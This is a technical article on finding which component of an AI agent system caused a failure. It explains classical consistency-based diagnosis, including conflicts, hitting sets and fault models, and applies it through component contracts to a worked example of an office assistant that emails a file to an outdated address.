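# Localizing the Source of Misbehavior in Multi-Component AI Agent Systems

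## Agent systems, their components and what counts as a fault

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary programs carry it out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, search the web and handle office paperwork. When an agent fails or does harm, somebody has to work out which of its parts to change, which is often harder than noticing the problem. Engineers faced a similar problem with circuits and other devices in the 1980s and developed consistency-based diagnosis, which compares what each part should do with what the whole device did to find parts that cannot all be working correctly. This method requires a description of how a working part behaves. It is easy to write one for an adder in a circuit, but much less clear that anyone can write one for a language model, whose behavior comes out of training. Many disagreements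 about diagnosing agents stem from this difference.

### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. It keeps nothing between calls and cannot open a file or send an email. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, describes a system that adds these abilities by running the model in a loop. The system takes in an observation and retrieves relevant information from its memory. The model reasons over both, makes a plan and chooses an action. A tool executes the action and returns a result, and the system records the exchange in memory before the loop repeats. The survey's formal model treats both the choice of action and the tool's result as random, so an agent may act differently when placed in the same situation twice.

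The scaffold is the software around the model that keeps this loop running (many authors call it the harness). A component is any part of the system, including the model, that someone can inspect, replace or repair on its own. The model makes the decisions. A prompt is text that the scaffold gives the model to describe its job, what it may do and how to format a command. A retriever searches a collection of documents or records and returns what matches. A memory store keeps text between steps or sessions, since the model cannot. A tool is a program that the model can call to act or to look something up, such as a mail client or a database query. A monitor watches the other components and can flag or block an action. Control flow is the code that decides what runs next and when to stop.

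Other sources divide the system differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by the company that makes the Claude models, divides it into model, harness, tools and environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach). Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, places the environment outside the agent. For diagnosis, the best division is into parts that somebody can repair. A model rented over the internet is therefore a single component for the customer, who has no access to its internals, but the company that trained it can divide it into many.

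The scaffold can greatly affect how well an agent performs, so it can also cause many of the agent's failures. Liu recalls an older result in which GPT-3.5, a weak model even then, went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of programming problems once engineers wrapped it in a loop that let it revise its work. With the loop, it outperformed a single unaided attempt by the much stronger GPT-4.

A trace is the record of a run, including messages, tool calls, results and, if it was logged, the input each component actually received. In ordinary software, the calls in a trace mostly follow fixed formats. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to keep agents working in service, point out that much of what passes between an agent's components is text that a model has just composed, so the trace has to record the contents of each step as well as the sequence of steps.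 They judge that existing records are often unreliable or incomplete. The logging code can also have bugs. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, found a popular agent framework that logged incorrect database metrics, which made it hard for developers to see what the agent had done.

### A file sent to an old address

Suppose an office assistant must email a customer their file. Retriever R, which includes the records it searches, looks up the customer's address. Model L, guided by the standing instructions in system prompt P, writes the send command, and email tool T carries it out. Monitor W must block any address other than the customer's current one. The file goes to an old address, and W does not block it.

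Several explanations fit these facts. R may have returned an outdated record, or it may have returned the right address and L copied a different one from an earlier message. P might contain a forgotten line telling the model to use the address on the last invoice, or T might fill in recipients from its own list of recent contacts. In each case, W's failure to catch the old address also needs explaining. W may check addresses against an outdated copy of the records.

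### Fault and failure

The standard vocabulary comes from dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service, as seen from outside, departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, which here means a defect in a component. Between the two is the error, the part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong and may later lead to a failure. If R's record was stale, the record is the fault, the old address in L's input is the error, and the file's arrival in a stranger's inbox is the failure.

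Many errors never spread outside the system. If W had blocked the send, there would still have been a fault and an error, but no misdelivered file. Faults can also lie dormant, producing no error until something activates them. W's list could have been outdated for months without consequence, because until that day every send went to a good address. A long run of successes is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works.

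Avižienis and colleagues call a fault the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". It is "adjudged" because calling something a fault means judging it against some standard. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one agent checks the refund policy and passes its finding to a second, which calls the refund tool. The first agent labels a field "reason", but the tool requires "refund_reason_code" and rejects the request. The failure appears at the tool call, and Wang and colleagues trace it to a change in the first agent's output format. That is sensible, but it assumes a prior agreement about the format. If the team had renamed the field on purpose and forgotten to update the tool, they could conclude from the same log that the fault was in the tool.

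The 2004 definitions also allow for failures in which the specification itself was inadequate. Suppose P tells L to use the address on file, but the customer has two. L can follow P exactly and still pick the old one. P should then be rewritten, even though checking it against the requirements its author had at the time would not have revealed a defect.

### Detection, localization and blame

Detection means noticing that a run failed, while localization, which most papers on agents call failure attribution, means finding the part that caused the failure. A traditional program often does some of both by stopping with an error message at the offending line. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that an agent can instead fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result.

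Wang and colleagues give two cases of this. A scheduling agent is told to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new slot, but it cancels first and then finds no slot. A reimbursement agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. Every tool call in both runs can return a success code. The agent's closing message doesn't show whether the task succeeded either. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, in which a booking agent may say that the flight is booked, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

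Random variation between runs makes both jobs harder. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A failed run may therefore succeed when repeated without any changes, so an engineer who edits a prompt between runs may wrongly credit the edit.

Localizing the source of a known failure by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled failed runs of multi-agent systems with the agent and step at which each went wrong. The work took each expert 23 to 31 hours, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

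Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment to test how much localization adds once detection is in place. They used 32 office and operations tasks, repeated each three times, and deliberately altered one decision in 72 of the 96 runs. A run passed if it ended in the right state with no unsafe actions along the way.

| What the system had | Runs passed | Mean tool steps |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 8.00 |
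| Repair after the run had failed | 50.0% | 16.11 |
| Detection during the run as well | 85.4% | 12.48 |
| Localization as well | 87.5% | 11.24 |

Most of the benefit came from detection. Localization shortened the recovery and rescued two more runs, a difference well within chance. However, the experiment measured only whether the system could rescue the run in progress, so it doesn't show how much localization helps with repairing the faulty component. An assistant that catches the old address and resends the file has helped the current customer, but if R's record is stale, the problem will recur.

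Localizing a fault can inform the question of which people are to blame, but it doesn't settle it. A clerk may have neglected to update the record, a vendor may have oversold the monitor, or a manager may have let the assistant send files unsupervised. The literature's wording can blur the distinction between fault and blame. Zhang and colleagues use "failure-responsible agent" to mean the agent whose mistake, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, and they imply no moral or legal judgment. The best place for a repair may also be a component with nothing wrong with it. For example, a team might add an address check to T because L is hard to change.

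### Why the source matters

If R holds a stale record, the remedy is to correct it, which may take a minute. If P contains a bad line, the line needs editing, and the new prompt needs testing on the other tasks that use it. If L tends to copy addresses from old messages, the remedy may be retraining or a different model, which is slow, expensive and likely to change behavior elsewhere. W needs its own repair in every case. Retraining L when R is at fault would be the most expensive choice, and the next file would still go to the same wrong inbox.

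Something similar happened to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Users complained that the model's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three causes outside the model's weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug in an efficiency feature discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which made it seem forgetful. And a new line in the system prompt, meant to curb wordiness, hurt the quality of its code. Engineers restored the earlier default, fixed the bug and deleted the line. Because the changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague general decline, and internal tests did not reproduce it at first. The discarded-reasoning bug alone took over a week to find and confirm.

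An earlier product from the same company, a research assistant, had a simpler version of the problem, which Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*. The assistant kept missing information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, bad choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing to the live system.

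Intuition about where to look can also mislead. *Know It, Act on It* is a 2026 study of assistants that remember users' preferences, and *Know It, Act on It* (2026) takes 722 cases in which an assistant could report a preference but did not act on it. The experimenters first handed the model the relevant past conversation, bypassing the retriever, and then stated the preference outright. A case that the first step cured was a retrieval failure. One that needed the second was a failure of comprehension, and whatever remained was a failure to apply what the model had been told. More than half the errors fell under comprehension. A team that assumed a memory problem and bought a better retriever would have left those untouched. (The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small one by current standards, so the proportions probably don't carry over.)

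There is no good census of where faults in agents lie. The closest is by Shah and colleagues, who classified 385 faults from 40 open-source projects. They placed 155 in infrastructure such as software dependencies and error handling, 86 in reasoning and control, 67 in context and memory, and 62 in tools and integrations. These figures don't show that the model is rarely the source, because the sample comes from closed bug reports and accepted code changes. Such a sample can miss faults that have no line of code to correct, such as a model occasionally picking the wrong address.

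Some systems already try to propose a fix as well as find the source of a fault. *Co-Harness* (2026) gives a language model the trace of a failed run and the scaffold's configuration, and asks it to choose a root cause from a fixed list, including an ambiguous prompt, a badly described tool, overflowing memory and an error by the agent itself. The model must also cite one event as evidence and propose a specific configuration change. This approach depends on the model choosing the right cause.

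### Three approaches and where they part

There are three main ways to get that answer. The first, closest to the theory from the 1980s, gives each component a contract, a checkable requirement on its behavior, and uses broken requirements to work out which components could be at fault. The second infers the source from recorded runs, using an LLM judge (a language model that reads the trace and gives a verdict), a statistical comparison of failed and successful runs, or a model trained for the purpose. The third restores a run to a chosen point, changes one thing, lets the system continue and checks whether the outcome changes.

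Some systems combine these methods. AgentRx, described in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, has a language model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and gives the list of violations to a judge. However, *HPFA* (2026), which proposes a method of the second kind, objects that checking runs against specifications can detect known patterns of failure without showing which component caused them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, favor rerunning the system because verdicts based on a finished trace cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it.

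The approaches differ on a few questions that underlie these objections. One is whether a language model can have a component model, which is a statement of what it does when it works. Contracts depend on this because they are only as good as what someone can truthfully write down about L. Another is whether a failure has a single source. Methods that identify one faulty component assume that it does, but the file was misdirected only because the address was old and the monitor let the file through. Inference from traces requires a record detailed enough to distinguish R's mistake from L's, which is impossible if nobody logged what R returned. When the failure is a harmful action, it is also unclear how far an engineer can safely rerun it or trust the monitor's report of what happened.

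## How consistency-based diagnosis finds faulty components

The classical theory comes from two papers in the same 1987 issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave it a logical foundation. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently reached equivalent definitions and built the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a program that diagnoses faults and also chooses what to measure next.

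Other diagnostic programs of the period relied on experience. MYCIN, a medical program, encoded experts' rules of thumb about which diseases usually cause which symptoms. Writing such rules requires past cases. Diagnosis from first principles needs only a device's design and an observation that conflicts with it, so it can work on a device that has never failed before.

### Describing the device

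Both papers use the same small circuit as an example. It has three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2), and its inputs are a = 3, b = 2, c = 2, d = 3 and e = 3.

| Component | What it computes | Value if everything works |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = a × c | 6 |
| M2 | Y = b × d | 6 |
| M3 | Z = c × e | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

F and G are the circuit's outputs. X, Y and Z are internal values that an engineer can read only with a probe. Here G reads 12, as it should, but F reads 10.

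Reiter's theory takes three inputs. The first is a finite list of components, COMPONENTS, which here holds the five parts in the table. The system description, SD, is a set of logical sentences that state how each component behaves and which output feeds which input. The observations, OBS, are sentences too, and here they record the five inputs and the two outputs. Reiter writes AB(M1) for "M1 is abnormal", meaning faulty, and ¬AB(M1) for "M1 is not abnormal". Each sentence about a component's normal behavior carries that condition:

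¬AB(M1) → X = a × c

In words, if M1 is working, then X is the product of a and c. If M1 is faulty, the sentence doesn't restrict X, which could have any value, including the right one.

A component model can constrain an output without predicting its exact value. One of Reiter's examples is the statement that a normal adult's heart beats between 70 and 90 times a minute. A reading of 80 is consistent with that statement, and a reading of 120 contradicts it. Contracts for agent components also need to allow more than one acceptable output.

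Diagnosis begins with the assumption that every component works, which means adding ¬AB(c) for each component c. If SD, OBS and these assumptions are consistent, there is nothing to diagnose. In the circuit they are inconsistent, because they imply that F is 12 but OBS records that F is 10. The method keeps SD and OBS and must determine which of the assumptions that components work to drop.

### Conflicts

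A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working. Formally, {c₁, …, cₖ} is a conflict if SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)} is inconsistent.

One conflict comes from the bad output. If M1 and M2 work, X and Y are both 6, and if A1 also works, F should be 12. But the observed F is 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict. M3 and A2 are not in the set because the reasoning didn't use them.

Another conflict is harder to see because it comes from G, the output with the correct value. This derivation assumes nothing about M2. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 also works, X and Y add up to 10, so Y must be 4. (This step infers an adder's input from its output, which is valid because the component model is an equation.) If M3 works, Z is 6. If A2 works too, G is 4 + 6 = 10. But the observed value of G is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict.

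Both conflicts are minimal, since removing any component removes the contradiction. Adding components to a conflict always gives another conflict, so listing the minimal ones is enough to represent them all.

GDE finds conflicts by passing values through the circuit and recording which components it relied on to derive each value. It derives X = 6 from M1 alone. It also derives X = 4, once from A1 and M2 and once from A1, A2 and M3. Since X cannot be both 6 and 4, combining the set behind X = 6 with each of the sets behind X = 4 gives the same two conflicts. When two derivations agree on a value, GDE draws no conclusion, because a faulty component may happen to give the right answer on these inputs.

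### From conflicts to diagnoses

A diagnosis is a set of components Δ such that calling every member of Δ faulty and every other component working is consistent with SD and OBS:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ} is consistent.

Calling all five components faulty satisfies this definition but is no use to anyone. Reiter therefore adds a principle of parsimony and keeps only the minimal diagnoses, those from which no component can be dropped. (Reiter's paper uses "diagnosis" for the minimal ones alone. The wider usage here is that of Hipler, Leucker and Rodler (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA*.)

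A minimal diagnosis does not always have the fewest components. A pair of components can be a minimal diagnosis even when some other component could explain the fault alone, as long as neither component in the pair could explain it alone. Reiter considered keeping only the diagnoses with the fewest components but rejected the idea because it would discard plausible double faults.

Diagnoses can be found from conflicts using hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. This is because a proposed diagnosis that contains no member of some conflict treats every component in that conflict as working, which is impossible by definition. If the proposal contains a member of every conflict, the components it treats as working don't include a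 whole conflict, so they can all be working. Calling the others faulty creates no new contradiction, because nothing in SD limits what a faulty component does. Only the minimal conflicts matter, since a set that shares a member with a small conflict also shares it with every larger conflict containing that one.

For the circuit, a diagnosis must include at least one member of each conflict, {M1, M2, A1} and {M1, M3, A1, A2}. M1 and A1 are in both conflicts, so each is a diagnosis on its own. M2 is only in the first, so it must be paired with M3 or A2 from the second. The minimal diagnoses are therefore {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

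These are easy to check against the numbers. If M1 alone is faulty, it outputs 4 instead of 6. If A1 alone is faulty, it adds 6 and 6 and gets 10. If M2 is faulty and A1 and M1 are not, then Y is 4, and G would be 10 unless another component were also faulty. M2 therefore cannot be the only fault, and either M3 outputs 8 or A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12.

Five components have 32 subsets, and 27 of them are diagnoses in the wide sense. The four minimal ones represent all 27, because adding more suspects to a diagnosis of this circuit always gives another diagnosis. A diagnosis is a set of parts that could be faulty given the evidence, not necessarily the parts that caused the failure.

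### The hitting-set tree and the cost of the search

Testing every subset of components is practical for a system with five components but not for one with a hundred, which has about 10³⁰ subsets. Reiter's procedure avoids most of the tests by building a tree. The root is any conflict, such as {M1, M2, A1}, and it has one branch for each member. Following a branch means assuming that its component is faulty. At the end of the branch, a theorem prover (a program that checks logical consistency) tests whether all the components not on the path could be working. If they could, the components on the path are a diagnosis. Otherwise, the prover returns a conflict that contains none of the components on the path, and the tree branches again from that conflict.

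For the circuit, the branches for M1 and A1 immediately give the diagnoses {M1} and {A1}. On the branch for M2, the prover returns {M1, M3, A1, A2}, which creates four new branches. Two of them, {M2, M1} and {M2, A1}, contain diagnoses already found, so the procedure closes them without running the prover. The other two give the diagnoses {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. The prover runs six times in total. Because the tree grows level by level, the procedure finds single faults before double faults, and an engineer who considers triple faults too unlikely can stop at the second level.

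Reiter added some shortcuts to keep the tree small, but Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (1989) that two of them can together lose a diagnosis. The first closes a branch if another branch has already reached the same set of components. The second applies when the prover returns a conflict that is a proper subset of an earlier one, and it removes the branches that only the larger conflict required. Their example has the conflicts {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}. The tree reaches the hitting set {a, b} by following a and then b, and it closes the duplicate path that follows b and then a. Later the prover returns {b}, which makes the "a" branch at the root unnecessary. Removing that branch destroys the only remaining path to {a, b}.

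They fixed this by using a graph in which both paths lead to a single shared node, which remains as long as either path does. The error arises only when the prover returns conflicts that are not minimal. In the example, {b} makes three of the other four conflicts redundant. GDE works from minimal conflicts, so it doesn't need this pruning step.

Consistency-based diagnosis is computationally hard in general. *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* (Feldman, Provan and van Gemund, 2014) reviews the known results. For arbitrary models in propositional logic, deciding whether there is a diagnosis with at most k faults is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Listing all the diagnoses is harder still, since there can be exponentially many. In full first-order logic, no procedure can always decide whether a set of sentences is consistent,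 which is why Reiter puts "algorithm" in quotation marks.

In practice, engineers don't list every possible diagnosis. De Kleer and Williams suggest generating only the most probable ones, and report that the work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of potential faults. Wassermann, in *Local Diagnosis*, first follows the connections from the observed values to find the relevant components, which in one example reduces eleven gates to three. Feldman and colleagues use a randomized search that may return a diagnosis with unnecessary components. On standard test circuits, it ran several orders of magnitude faster than two exact methods.

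The office assistant that sent a file to an old address has five components, like the circuit. A laptop could test all 32 subsets instantly, but writing SD would be hard.

### Choosing the next measurement

Four minimal diagnoses are too many to act on, so the engineer has to take another reading. GDE chooses which one by using probabilities.

De Kleer and Williams assume that each component is faulty with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A set of k faulty components among five then has the prior probability 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁵⁻ᵏ. Before anyone reads the outputs, the chance that nothing is broken is 0.951. After reading F = 10 and G = 12, GDE discards every set that is inconsistent with the readings and rescales the rest to sum to 1. {M1} and {A1} now have probability 0.478 each. {M2, M3} and {M2, A2} have about 0.005 each, because a given single fault is 99 times as likely as a given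 double fault. A full application of Bayes' rule would also favor sets that predicted the readings over sets that merely allowed them, but De Kleer and Williams found that leaving this out rarely changes how many measurements are needed.

The engineer can probe X, Y or Z. If M1 is the only faulty part, its output, X, is 4. If A1 is the only faulty part, X is 6. Both diagnoses predict that Y and Z are 6. Probing X will therefore distinguish between these two leading diagnoses, while probing Y or Z will probably give a 6, which fits both.

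GDE makes the same choice by calculating entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th diagnosis. H is zero when one diagnosis is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With two equally likely diagnoses and base-2 logarithms, H is one bit, and a reading that rules one out reduces it to zero. For each possible probe, GDE calculates the entropy that would remain after each value the probe might show, then averages these entropies, weighted by how likely each value is. It recommends the probe with the lowest average. GDE looks only one step ahead because planning the best sequence of probes would take too much computation.

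De Kleer and Williams convert the result to a score where 0 is ideal and 1 means the probe would provide no new information. X scores 0.28, Y scores 0.94 and Z scores 0.97.

Suppose the engineer probes X and finds 6. That rules out M1 as the only fault, and the probability of {A1} rises to 0.942. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when some candidate approaches a threshold such as 0.9, so the engineer might reasonably replace A1 now.

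Blaming A1 would be a mistake, because it works correctly in this example. M2 and A2 are faulty. M2's output is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high, so the errors cancel at G. Probing Y next scores 0.90, barely better than useless, because the probe is almost certain to show 6. It shows 4 instead, which proves that M2 and at least one other component are faulty. Probing Z then gives 6, which raises the probability of {M2, A2} to 0.970. The remaining 3% covers the possibility that another component is also faulty but produces no error on these inputs.

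The calculation was right at every stage given what was known at the time, and double faults like this one are rare if components fail independently. De Kleer and Williams advise a higher threshold when a wrong diagnosis would be costly.

Some habits of good repair technicians follow from the same arithmetic. When a chain of four identical parts has a correct input and a wrong output, the best place to probe is the middle, as in a binary search. If the first part is instead two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, the best place is just after that part.

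A reading can also contradict every current diagnosis. Reiter considers what would happen if Y turned out to be 5, when {M1} and {A1} predict 6 and the two double faults predict 4. M2 must then be faulty, F requires a fault in M1 or A1, and G requires one in M3 or A2, which makes four new diagnoses with three members each. Reiter proved that if every current diagnosis predicts whether a reading will have a certain value, any new diagnosis contains all the components of one that the reading ruled out, plus at least one more. Because each current diagnosis already includes at least one fault, the new ones include at least two, so someone who is sure that there is only one fault can just cross off suspects.

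### Weak and strong fault models

The circuit's description covers only what working components do, which Feldman and colleagues call a weak fault model. A strong fault model also describes what a component does when it is broken, for example that a faulty gate always outputs 0.

The weak version doesn't require anyone to foresee how components break, but it allows absurd explanations. In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989), de Kleer and Williams pointed out that most such methods treat a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to stay lit forever, even when disconnected.

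Their revised program, Sherlock, gives each component several modes, each with its own probability. In one example, three inverters (gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) are connected in a row. The input is 0, and the final output is 0 when it should be 1. Under a weak model, all three are equally suspect. But if the first two usually fail by sticking at 1 and the third by sticking at 0, the first inverter's usual fault would not explain the problem, because its output should be 1 anyway. After one more test input, the second and third inverters each have about a 46% probability of being faulty, and the first has about 7%.

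Strong models can produce wrong diagnoses when the list of faults is incomplete. Suppose the description of the multiplier circuit also included the rule that a broken multiplier always outputs 0. X and Y could then only be 0 or 6, and no combination of those adds up to 10. The method would conclude with certainty that A1 was faulty, when the faulty components were actually M2 and A2. Sherlock guards against this by giving every component an "unknown" mode that predicts nothing and therefore never contradicts an observation. This mode has a low probability, so it ranks low unless the known faults fail to explain the observations.

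Extra modes enlarge the search because n components with k modes each have kⁿ possible states instead of 2ⁿ. Four modes would turn the circuit's 32 possibilities into 1,024. Minimal diagnoses also no longer represent all the others, because under a strong model, adding a fault to a valid diagnosis can make it invalid. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a gate stuck at 1, which explains a wrong output of 1. If a later gate on the same path were stuck at 0, it would block the bad signal, and the two faults together would not explain the output.

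A diagnosis program can also use fault models to prove that some components are working. Struss and Dressler (1989), in *"Physical Negation": Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine*, extended GDE to do this by checking whether a component's being faulty would explain the observations. Friedrich and colleagues, in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models*, specified only what cannot happen, such as a disconnected bulb giving light. For descriptions made of simple if-then rules, they showed that finding a first diagnosis this way takes polynomial time, whereas full fault models require exponential time in the worst case.

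### What the method assumes

The method depends on five assumptions, the last of which matters only for ranking diagnoses.

1. Someone can correctly state what each component does when it works. GDE treats every mismatch between model and device as a defect in the device. De Kleer and Williams observe that a scientist testing a theory does the opposite, trusting the device and blaming the model. For a language model, it may be unclear which of the two to blame.

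2. The connections are known. The second conflict in the circuit depends on Y feeding both adders. Reiter's description states the connections without any "if working" condition, so the method cannot suspect a broken wire. If probes at the two ends of a wire gave different values, SD and OBS would contradict each other and there would be no diagnosis at all, unless someone had listed the wire as a component.

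3. The observations are reliable. If the meter had misread F, the method would have accused working parts. GDE also assumes that taking a reading doesn't disturb the device and that a value stays the same once someone has measured it, which excludes faults that come and go. Later work relaxes this last condition. Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu, in *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, extend the approach to machines such as printers, and Hipler and colleagues let a component be faulty at one moment and working at another.

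4. The list of components is complete and fixed in advance. Reiter concedes that the theory cannot handle bridge faults, which are accidental connections between wires, for this reason. Under a weak fault model the result carries no warning that the real culprit is missing from the list, because blaming enough of the listed components always restores consistency.

5. Components fail independently. GDE needs this to calculate the probability of a multiple fault from the failure rates of single parts, and de Kleer and Williams admit in their 1989 paper that it is "sometimes unfounded". Dropping it would require a great deal of data on which faults occur together. In the office assistant, a retriever and a monitor that consult the same outdated records will fail together, and a calculation that assumes independence will rank that pair as a rare coincidence.

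## The case for diagnosing agents from component contracts

Even if nobody can fully describe how a working language model behaves, most of an agent's other parts are ordinary programs. Consistency-based diagnosis can also work with a very incomplete description of a part, as long as everything in the description is true.

Retrievers, tools, monitors and control flow are code, and their documentation usually states what they should do. An email tool that sends a message to the address it is given is no harder to describe than an adder. Researchers already diagnose ordinary software this way. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025), for example, applies one approach to both C programs and Boolean circuits.

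For the language model, a contract can replace a full component model. Correctness for an agent is often "distributional rather than point-valued", as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* puts it, so the contract restricts only the parts of the output that matter. The office assistant's model can word its email in many ways, but the recipient field must contain one particular address, which a string comparison can check. A weak fault model is enough, so there is no need to describe how the language model fails.

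### The office assistant in logic

To keep the contracts short, let c be the customer's current address, r the address that retriever R returns, m the recipient that model L writes in its command, and s the address to which email tool T sends the file. Let u be the statement that system prompt P contains an instruction for L to use the address from R.

| Component | Contract | In logic |
|---|---|---|
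| R | Return the customer's current address | ¬AB(R) → r = c |
| P | Tell L to use the address from R | ¬AB(P) → u |
| L | If P says so, put the address from R in the command | ¬AB(L) ∧ u → m = r |
| T | Send to the address in the command | ¬AB(T) → s = m |
| W | Block any send to an address other than the current one | ¬AB(W) ∧ s ≠ c → blocked |

The file went to an old address, so s ≠ c, and monitor W did not block it. The text of P is stored, so an engineer can read it without consulting any trace. Suppose P contains an instruction for L to use the address from R, which makes u true.

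If R, L and T all work, then r = c, m = r and s = m, so the file should have gone to the current address. It didn't, so {R, L, T} is a conflict. W's contract gives another conflict. W should have blocked the file because it was going to a wrong address, but the file went through. This follows without assuming that any other component works, so {W} is a conflict by itself.

Every diagnosis must therefore include W and at least one of R, L and T, so the minimal diagnoses are {R, W}, {L, W} and {T, W}. The engineer knows before opening the trace that W and at least one other component need repair.

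The trace then shows that R returned the old address. This contradicts R's contract, so {R} is a conflict and the larger conflict {R, L, T} is redundant. Only {R, W} remains. If L copied what it received and T sent the file to the address in the command, both kept their contracts. If the trace had shown R returning the current address, the suspects would have been L and T, and L's command would have shown which was at fault.

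*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) proves that, for weak fault models like this one, a component's fault is formally an "actual cause" of the contradiction exactly when the component belongs to a minimal diagnosis. Assuming R is faulty removes the contradiction only if W is also assumed faulty, and vice versa.

Writing contracts down also exposes choices that are easy to miss in conversation. The contract above has W check the file's actual destination address. If W instead checked L's command before T handled it, W could not catch T swapping the address afterward. The conflicts would then be {R, L, T} and {T, W}, and the minimal diagnoses would be {T}, {R, W} and {L, W}. Similarly, if nobody had read the prompt, P would join the first conflict, and {P, W} would be a fourth diagnosis.

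A contract can also represent a shared cause. If R and W look up addresses in the same records, the engineer can list those records as a component, D, and require only that R and W use them correctly. Once the trace shows that R returned the old address, the minimal diagnoses are {D} and {R, W}. A single stale record can then explain both the bad lookup and the monitor's failure to flag it, without assuming two independent faults.

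The trace makes the logic much simpler because an engineer can check a component's contract separately when the trace records that component's input and output. Without the trace, reaching a contradiction took three contracts chained together. If the trace covered every component, each minimal conflict would have one member, and the only minimal diagnosis would be the set of components that broke their contracts. Finding that set doesn't require a hitting-set algorithm, which may be why most contract-based tools for agents don't include one.

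### Writing contracts for real agents

The example is small, but people can write such requirements for the places where real agents call a model. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 of these places in 40 open-source systems. One language model agent described the job of each call without copying the rules in its code. Another agent, which saw only this description, worked out what the call must guarantee. It kept a requirement only if some failure could happen without it and no legitimate answer would violate it. Human reviewers checked the resulting 2,699 requirements.

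The programs failed to adequately enforce 63% of these requirements, and only 5.3% of the call sites satisfied their whole contract. For example, STORM, a research assistant, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to reply with exactly "Yes." or "No." The code checks only whether the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no". Weng and colleagues also triggered 38 faults of this kind in running systems, and a small code change that enforced the missing requirement stopped each one. Developers can therefore fix such faults in the scaffold even when the bad output comes from the model.

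Contracts can also separate an agent's mistakes from faults in its environment. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write each contract as an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. Their program, ContrAgent, checks a trace of tool calls without using a language model and reports which contract failed, at which action, and whether the assumption or the guarantee was broken. If R returns an old address, L's assumption fails, so L has broken no guarantee. On 571 records of agent behavior, ContrAgent had an F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, of 91.8% at telling unsafe runs from safe ones. GPT-4o scored 74.4% and people about 89%, but a judge built on Gemini 2 did better than ContrAgent.

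Xiao and colleagues look for minimal sets of contradictory statements only among the contracts, to find rules that no agent could satisfy together. When a run fails, ContrAgent lists the broken contracts and leaves the rest of the diagnosis to an operator. Many of the listed contracts can be irrelevant to the failure. In customer-service tests, 97% to 99% of the successful runs by Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, so an engineer who found the same violation in a failed run would learn almost nothing about why it failed.

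Randomness also makes this kind of diagnosis harder. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that software contracts don't transfer directly to agents, because prompts replace typed interfaces and behavior varies between runs. It uses contracts that an agent has to satisfy only with a certain probability. A single breach of such a contract doesn't contradict the assumption that the component works, so the simple consistency test above no longer applies. Some of what people want from a model may also be impossible to express in a contract.

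### Broken constraints as evidence for a judge

Some breaches are irrelevant, so several systems let a language model decide which ones mattered. *BLADE* (2026) audits how each agent in a team uses the information it receives from the others. It cites Reiter's theory, but treats the audit's findings as revisable evidence and leaves the final verdict to a model. The reasons it gives are that a later step may correct a breach, a breach may have no effect, and the audit may miss the decisive error.

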